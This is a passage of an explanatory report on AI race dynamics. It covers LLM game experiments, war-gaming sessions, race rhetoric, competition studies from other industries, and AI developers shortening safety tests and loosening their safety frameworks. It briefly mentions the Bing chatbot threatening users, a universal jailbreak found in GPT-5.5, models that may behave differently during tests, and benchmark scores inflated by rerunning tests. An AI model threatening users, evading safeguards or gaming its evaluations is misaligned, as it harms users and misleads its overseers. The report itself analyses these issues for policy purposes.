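A model's share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious of these descriptions and the boldest. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. When the researchers tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison. A model that loses track of the score cannot meaningfully respond to falling behind, so these races neither confirm nor refute the finding about people.

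### Role-playing governments and companies

Games with more freedom give players other ways to respond to a leader. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players usually formed four teams, such as the US and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams divided their research between new abilities and safety, and took political actions they invented themselves, some in secret. A team that deployed the most advanced kind of AI had to roll dice to find out whether the AI was safe.

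When all research was public, the companies in the game almost always began to race. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which risk is high when two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, although nobody ran matching sessions with secret research for comparison. Companies worked hard to persuade governments that AI safety was important, but those closest to the most advanced AI often ignored safety in their own research until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy this AI the option to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

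In quite a few sessions, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, for example by breaking into its computers. The 2013 model leaves out this danger, because in that model a team that is far behind can do nothing about the leader. If such attacks are possible, a large lead is a less reliable source of time for safety, since a desperate rival may try to steal or destroy it. The leader also has a reason to deploy before the attack comes.

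The players knew of the risks. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But the players had nothing real to lose, and the rules encouraged competition by setting conditions for victory. The three people who ran the sessions had also designed the game, decided the results of many actions and helped write the paper. They relied on their memories and on written records of 17 sessions. Their account helps identify ways a race could go wrong, but it cannot show how often real companies would behave like this.

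### Can talk of a race start one?

If beliefs about rivals affect safety, people who spread those beliefs can affect it too, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018. They accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they thought this talk could also make conflict more likely, and proposed describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation.

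A developer that hears about a race expects its rivals to hurry, so it hurries too. The rivals notice and speed up, which makes the claim of a race look correct. The race that Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out also starts from expectations alone.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, applied the argument to countries. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* (2019), he argued that the real danger was that the perception of a race would lead every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that any one country would fall behind. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he added that military competition in AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still considered the competition dangerous, partly because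 countries that believed in a race might shorten their testing.

During the Cold War, in the late 1950s, many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few and that the United States was ahead. By then, the "missile gap" had helped to justify a larger American missile programme. Photographs could settle the question because missile sites are large and stay in one place. A rival's unreleased AI model is much harder to observe, so a false belief about it could last longer.

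Something similar may have happened with AI in 2017. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

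An article in Transformer also questions whether China is racing towards AGI today. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government's latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. The state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. However, the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and a government could keep a military project out of its published plans. The article also does not independently support the earlier argument, because it is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

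Companies can gain from the idea of a race whether or not it is accurate. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This shows people using a perceived race to argue against a specific precaution. It does not prove that fear of China defeated the bill, because opponents had other arguments too.

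In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safety rules and becoming dominant in AI. If two competing countries both act on this belief, they start a race to the bottom in regulation. This could affect developers greatly, though indirectly, by leaving them without common safety rules.

### The case for treating the race as real

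Many people in government and industry believe that the rivalry is real and that losing it would be worse than taking some risks with safety. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

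Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Under his proposal, as Transformer describes it, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to the most important computer chips. By the leader's rule in the 2013 model, slowing a rival gives the leader a larger lead, which it could use to take precautions. But it might not take them, and the role-playing sessions suggest that a rival might attack before the leader had the chance.

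The fear of falling behind has some historical support. According to Scharre's 2021 article, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose by only 7% in Russia, which industrialised later. The early industrial countries also gained military power. Even if AI is more like electricity than a missile, it could change which countries are powerful.

Chinese companies are also clearly competing, whatever their government's plans for AGI. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models released by ten leading Chinese AI companies in September 2026, according to the Indian news outlet NDTV. NDTV itself counted at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from the main American developers that month. NDTV also reports that President Trump told American developers they could not risk slowing down because "whoever wins AI, wins". The number of releases is a poor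 measure of who is ahead, since a small update counts as much as a major new model. But these counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies have no serious Chinese competitors.

Much of the disagreement is about enmity, the 2013 model's term for how bad one side thinks a rival's win would be compared with an AI disaster. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as a disaster has a reason to accept a high risk of disaster to prevent it, but someone who thinks it would be unwelcome but tolerable does not. The model cannot show which view is right. However, if both sides think the other's lead would be as bad as a disaster, the danger grows for both, even if each is right to distrust the other.

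Even if the rivalry is real, it also does not determine which precautions to give up, since some take very little time. Abiri accepts that AI creates national security problems but argues that solving them requires stronger regulation.

A company also can't use its country's lead to judge how much time it can spare, because each large American developer competes with other American developers as well as with Chinese ones. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, a San Francisco company that waited a month could lose its customers to another in the same city. A company that gives China as its reason for skipping a test may really be worried about an American competitor.

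## Can competition make products safer instead?

Parents buying a child seat will often pay more for one that did well in crash tests, and few travellers would choose an airline known for crashes to save a little money. In markets like these, a company that cuts corners on safety can lose customers to a more careful rival. If customers also want safe AI, competition should reward the developers that provide it.

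Askell and colleagues accept that markets give companies reasons to make products safe. Their account of how this works implies four conditions:

- Buyers can tell how safe a product is, before or soon after they buy it.
- The harm from an unsafe product falls mainly on the buyer.
- When a product fails, people quickly find out which product it was and why.
- Courts or regulators make companies pay for harm that customers would ignore, or set a minimum standard.

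Under competition, buyers get only as much safety as they want. In the 1950s, Ford offered seat belts as a $27 extra, and reportedly only about 2% of its customers bought them. American law required belts in new cars from 1968.

### Two experiments with hospital competition

England's National Health Service (NHS) has made its hospitals compete under two different sets of rules, with opposite results for heart attack patients.

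In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and people had little information about the quality of their care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, used differences in competition between places and over time to measure the effect of competition. Their working paper, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), measured competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive and also used changes in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. Competition shortened waiting times, but more heart attack patients died. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had let unmeasured quality decline to improve waiting times, which everyone could see.

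In 2006, new rules required family doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and a website showed distances and waiting times. The NHS paid a set amount for each patient based on diagnosis, so hospitals could not attract patients by charging less. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes a study of the results by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, who had also worked on the earlier study. Patients began to favour hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better heart attack survival. Hospitals with the most competition had a 30-day heart attack survival rate 2.3 percentage points higher than those with the least, with no detectable increase in spending. There was a similar gap in deaths from all causes.

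The 2006 reform also let hospitals keep any money they saved, so patient choice may not explain the whole improvement. But the two studies used the same measure in the same health service, so the reversal is hard to dismiss. Competition helped when hospitals could win patients through better care, and did harm when they could win business by lowering prices and letting care that nobody measured get worse.

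Customers of AI companies can compare price, speed and the quality of ordinary answers within minutes, but they can't easily find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon or whether it behaves differently during tests. Airline passengers can't inspect flight software either, but they can rely on regulators to do it. AI customers can rely partly on outside evaluators and system cards, although developers write the system cards themselves.

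### When being first matters more than quality

Good public information about quality may not be enough to prevent corner-cutting if most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so anyone can see the quality of the work. But the first team to publish gets most of the credit.

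Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Projects near the top of the predicted range were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than projects near the bottom. Scientists finished the top projects about two and a half months faster, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

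Important proteins might be harder to study, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, the difference in quality shrank by only about 10%. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible and which published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a project's promise rose, as one would expect if competition caused part of the decline.

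Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked each biologist to imagine a project and randomly told them that the chance of another team working on something very similar was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told that a rival was likely planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for the others. They also scored 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would do before submitting the paper. For more demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment, the drop was between 5% and 10%.

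This comparison is useful because some participants had no likely rival, unlike in the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. But the biologists only said what they would do, and only about one in ten of those invited completed the survey. The biologists also planned to cut their time far more than their checks, so competition may have made them work faster as well as less carefully.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by doing the work again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also improve a model after release, but that doesn't undo the harm the model has already caused.

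### Customers who prefer a lenient test

Competition can also make things worse when customers know what they are getting. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them at a fixed price. A driver whose car pollutes too much usually wants it to pass anyway, since other people breathe most of the fumes. The garage wants to please the driver, who may return for years of repairs.

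In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Since only 7% of cars failed, this is equivalent to about one failure in 80 becoming a pass. Bennett and colleagues estimate that facilities would have failed at least 39,000 more cars over the four years if none had had a competitor that close.

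Several details suggest that the garages were cheating to keep customers. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. Competition affected the results of cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, but had little effect on those of newer cars. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones. Bennett and colleagues still caution that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open.

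AI customers can be in the same position as these drivers. Someone who wants help with a dangerous request may prefer the model with the weakest safeguards. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who did not choose it. A developer that pays an outside company to test its models could also shop around for a lenient tester, as the drivers did.

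Other AI failures do hurt the customer. A business whose AI assistant deletes its files or leaks its plans has a strong reason to switch to a more careful supplier. Competition could therefore improve reliability and data security while developers neglect precautions that mainly protect people other than their customers.

### Tracing failures and paying for them

Airlines have a further reason to be careful. A crash is public, flight recorders help investigators find the cause, and everyone knows which company made the aircraft. Many AI failures are much harder to trace. A person who is refused a loan may never learn that an AI system contributed to the bank's decision. If false material from many AI systems gradually makes people trust online sources less, as Askell and colleagues warn, nobody can assign the damage to one developer.

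Waiting for failures also means the public suffers them first. This may be tolerable for a faulty kettle, but some AI failures could be catastrophic or irreversible. Legal liability is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, at least $90 billion of the loss would fall on others. Rules that apply before release could help, and some governments have passed AI laws since Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019. But regulators who can't measure the danger may set rules that are too loose or too strict.

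General-purpose AI therefore meets the four conditions only in part. A specialised product can meet them more fully. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading X-rays can compare the software's answers with later diagnoses, and in many countries a medical regulator must approve the product first.

### The Ford Pinto

Critics of corner-cutting often cite two disasters from industries where buyers do care about safety. The first involved the Ford Pinto, which went on sale in 1970. Ford developed it in response to Volkswagen and Japanese manufacturers, who were winning American customers in the late 1960s with cheap, compact cars. According to a 1977 *Mother Jones* article, development took about 25 months, compared with the usual 43.

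The Ford Pinto's fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it against sharp parts and tear it open. Ford's crash tests had revealed the problem at about 20 miles per hour. In 1978, the American road safety regulator reported 38 known cases of leaks or fires after rear-end collisions, in which 27 people had died. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. A California appeals court found in 1981 that Ford had known of the danger and could have fixed it at little cost.

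The famous memo in which Ford weighed $11 a car against $200,000 for each death is weaker evidence than it seems. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford wrote it for the regulator, about fuel leaks in rollovers of all American cars, and not to make a decision about the Pinto's tank. Schwartz also argued that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although it did worse in rear-end fires. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980.

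Ford's knowledge of the fault is better documented than its motive for not fixing it. Foreign competition explains the hurry and the low target price, but a company without rivals might also have left the fault unfixed to save a few dollars on each car.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The evidence about motive is stronger for the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that would use about 15% less fuel. The next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but chose to put new engines on the 737 because this was faster.

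The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without fully reassessing what would happen if it went wrong, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also worked to avoid a simulator training requirement, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators imposed one. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

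In 2020, a US House committee blamed Boeing's mistaken technical assumptions and lack of openness, and poor oversight by the aviation regulator. It said competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led to efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule.

Investigators disagree about how much others were to blame. Indonesia's report on the first crash also cited a badly calibrated sensor and the crew's response. American investigators said Ethiopia's report on the second crash should have covered the pilots' performance more fully. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

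The market did punish Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. The prospect of such losses had not prevented the mistakes, even though aviation has far better crash investigation and regulation than AI.

### Why famous disasters can't show how often competition causes harm

Suppose companies launch 1,000 products, 500 under pressure from a close rival and 500 without it, and five in each group end in disaster. A writer looking for examples could accurately describe five disasters in which a company had hurried to catch up, even though pressure made no difference to the number of disasters.

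To measure how competition affects safety, researchers also need to study hurried launches that went well and disasters that happened without competition. The Chernobyl reactor, for example, exploded in 1986 at a state-owned power station with no competitors. Investigators are more likely to search a company's messages for complaints about deadlines after a disaster, but similar messages probably exist at many companies whose products turned out to be safe.

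The studies of hospitals, proteins and emissions tests avoid much of this problem because they include thousands of ordinary cases. But none is about AI, and their results depend heavily on what customers could see and who bore the harm. Air travel became much safer in the decades when Boeing and Airbus competed, while regulators and crash investigators held both to common standards.

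## What have AI developers cut when rivals were close?

Accusations of corner-cutting in AI mostly concern the time companies allow for testing, the safety reports they publish and the conditions they set for release. In each case, the question is again whether the company knowingly weakened a precaution because of a rival.

### The chatbot launches of February 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had developed a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it for general use. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said Google was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

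According to *The New York Times*, Google managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the company proposed in slides from January 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. It also planned a "green lane" to get faster approval from the staff who checked whether its AI products were fair and ethical.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "the race starts today". On 8 February, Reuters pointed out that an advertisement for Bard showed the chatbot making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

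Investors may have sold Google's shares because it had been careless, but they had also just seen Microsoft challenge its main business. If they sold because Google seemed to be behind, the fall in its share price gave it a reason to hurry even more.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tried it before the launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that another had warned its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, reportedly overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards.

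The evidence that competition motivated Google is unusually good, because Google had much the same technology before and after a rival's release but became less cautious soon after it. Google also knew of the dangers from its reviewers' warnings. The evidence that it skipped a precaution is weaker, since it carried out a review and limited the launch. Critics can reasonably answer that a review is of little use if managers overrule it to keep up with rivals.

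*The New York Times* reported that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in 2022 that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. After ChatGPT's success, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. Microsoft has described the pace of the release as "frantic", according to Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas.

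Within days of the launch, users found that the Bing chatbot could threaten them or declare its love for them in long conversations. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. It said long sessions could confuse the model, and argued that the only way to improve such a new kind of product was to let people use it.

Microsoft had some warning of this behaviour, because a user in India, where it had tested an early version, complained in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had run tests in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed that some tests had used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the board reviewed it.

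Bypassing the board is a clearer case of cutting a safety corner than anything known about Bard, because the two companies had set up the board themselves. But the complaint from India came a week before ChatGPT's release, so the rush that followed the release cannot explain the Indian tests. Microsoft may already have been hoping to overtake Google, or it may have failed to follow its own procedure.

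### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet the launch date. One person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

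OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had enough time to finish the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

Some of the safety work fell outside that week. Outside specialists began attacking GPT-4o in early March, about two and a half months before launch, according to miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Their work continued until late June. OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after the launch, so customers deciding whether to use the model before then had no system card to consult.

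GPT-4o stayed within OpenAI's limit for release, so the short test did not lead the company to break that rule. But a team with only a week has little time to repeat a test that gives an odd result, and may feel unable to report a problem that would delay the launch. OpenAI launched the model a day before Google's conference, which suggests that it wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements, but the timing could have been a marketing decision that did not affect the tests. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in 2025 alleges that the company brought the launch forward to beat Google.

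### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut its testing periods sharply. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which summarises the report, says staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, but some now had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless". A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

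OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days later, it added in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that new training methods let it produce better models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment".

Under this framework, every model that might be dangerous enough to be covered goes through automated tests. A group of OpenAI managers called the Safety Advisory Group then decides whether to ask for a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. These slower tests have become optional for some models. This saves a lot of time if the automated tests reliably identify the models that need more study, but if they miss a dangerous ability, there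 may be no further tests to find it.

The difference between six months and a few days exaggerates how much scrutiny was lost. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, while many later models were modest improvements on ones OpenAI had already tested. The six months also included work to make GPT-4 safer, as well as testing. But automation doesn't explain why outside experts would need less time to invent new attacks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in "a relatively short time" before the model's release that April.

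OpenAI had far fewer serious competitors when it tested GPT-4 than in 2025, so the shorter testing in 2025 is consistent with the claim that competition shortens testing. OpenAI could also have learned to test faster. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know whether testers asked for more time and, if managers refused, why.

More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over more comprehensive ones, according to the list of changes at the end of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The change could look like a concession to speed from outside the company.

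### Testing the models of 2026

Many developers let outsiders test a model before release but don't disclose for how long, as miclchen warns. Even a published access date can mislead, because an evaluator who received access seven days before launch may have had less than seven days to work, and the developer may have changed the model since sending it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But AISI could not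 check the final version properly.

OpenAI fixed a weakness that an outside test had found, which is how such testing should work, but it released the model before AISI had confirmed the fix. If a longer delay would have allowed that check, OpenAI skipped a precaution that had just proved useful. There is no public evidence that a rival's plans were the reason.

OpenAI first offered the next major release, GPT-5.6, only to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its abilities. It opened the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A company that waits at a government's request loses less to its competitors if they have to wait too.

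OpenAI has also begun to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #197*. They could start work while a model is in development, long before a launch date is set.

### System cards that came late or not at all

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their significant new models, including safety test results. Having made this promise, they can hardly deny knowing that publication mattered.

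Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. It published the first version of the model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April. Experts criticised the card for containing very little about the safety tests, and Google added a more detailed report later that month. Google explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model. If an "experimental" label is enough to postpone the report, a company in a hurry can always release a model before reporting on its safety.

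OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI later added that the model was less capable than o3 and offered no new ways of interacting with it, and in May published some safety results for it on a new website. The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published on 15 April applies to every frontier model released outside the company and to smaller updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. OpenAI decides which models qualify. The omission is therefore consistent with OpenAI's rules, but outsiders had no report with which to check its judgement that GPT-4.1 did not qualify.

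xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for not publishing the results, although OpenAI had itself published GPT-4o's card months late.

A system card can also be published on time but lack detail. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not always explain how the company ran its tests, a criticism that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). One of their examples was an internal test of how often the model makes things up. They also said that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores for marketing. OpenAI did state that its scores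 were the highest at any level of effort and explained further conditions in footnotes, so readers could see that the figures were favourable.

A company that has finished its tests can still save days or weeks by releasing a model before writing up the results, so competitive pressure plausibly plays a role. But a developer may also publish little to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment, and a company without rivals would still want to avoid embarrassment.

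### What two indexes add

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI developers out of 100 for how much they publish about matters such as training data, risks and economic effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31.

The fall is hard to interpret. In 2025 the researchers changed the criteria for the first time and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not fully comparable. The companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. They may withhold this information to protect themselves from competitors or copyright lawsuits, so their secrecy does not necessarily mean that they tested their models less.

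Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, with transparency scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from the university's AI institute (HAI), concludes that these scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not on incentives common to the whole industry. This counts against the simple claim that competition forces every developer to the same low standard. However, IBM is not racing to build the most capable models, so it may have less to lose by being open.

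The other index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades run from A (4 points) to F (0). Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

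In the previous edition, from December 2025, the same three companies led with grades of C+ or C, and the other five received a D or D−, according to Fortune (2025). No company failed then, but Mistral was not yet included. The three leaders changed little in half a year, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh place and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Competitive pressure alone would not easily explain why some companies improved as others got worse.

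The index measures expert opinion. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some of its recommendations still identify specific gaps. For example, the institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely, "rather than after". The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. Unlike testing periods, these promises are in public documents.

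### Safeguards that depend on a rival

The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest to follow. OpenAI's earlier rule comes from the first version of its framework, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023).

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only models with a remaining risk of "'medium' or below can be deployed" (2023) | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" (2025) |
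| Anthropic | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (2024) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (2026) |

The later OpenAI wording applies if another developer releases a system that has dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. Before relaxing them, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

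The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 for strength, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 2, and so could another company with the same rule. OpenAI and that company would not keep undercutting each other, but the least careful company, the rival at 3, would have lowered the standard for both and could lower it again by going down to 1.

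A less conspicuous part of the framework has the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards, when it decides whether the safeguards for any dangerous model are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without the public announcement that the special clause requires.

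OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 rules are hard to compare because they define risk levels differently. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards and could not release anything above "medium". Under the 2025 rules, "High" describes what a model could do before OpenAI adds safeguards, and the company must still sufficiently reduce the risk before release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, contrast the old ban with the more permissive new rules, but a model with high capability and strong safeguards might have passed under both. The clause about rivals more clearly loosened the rules.

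OpenAI also stopped using the framework to test its models' ability to persuade people, which was one of the original risk categories. It argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's new definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not mention competitors, so this change may weaken a precaution without being evidence that competition leads developers to cut safety measures.

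OpenAI may soon change these rules again. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But in a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

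Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, the company will maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It recommends stricter standards for more capable future models, but does not promise to meet them alone.

Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

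The new policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research in sensitive fields such as AI. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may end this delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

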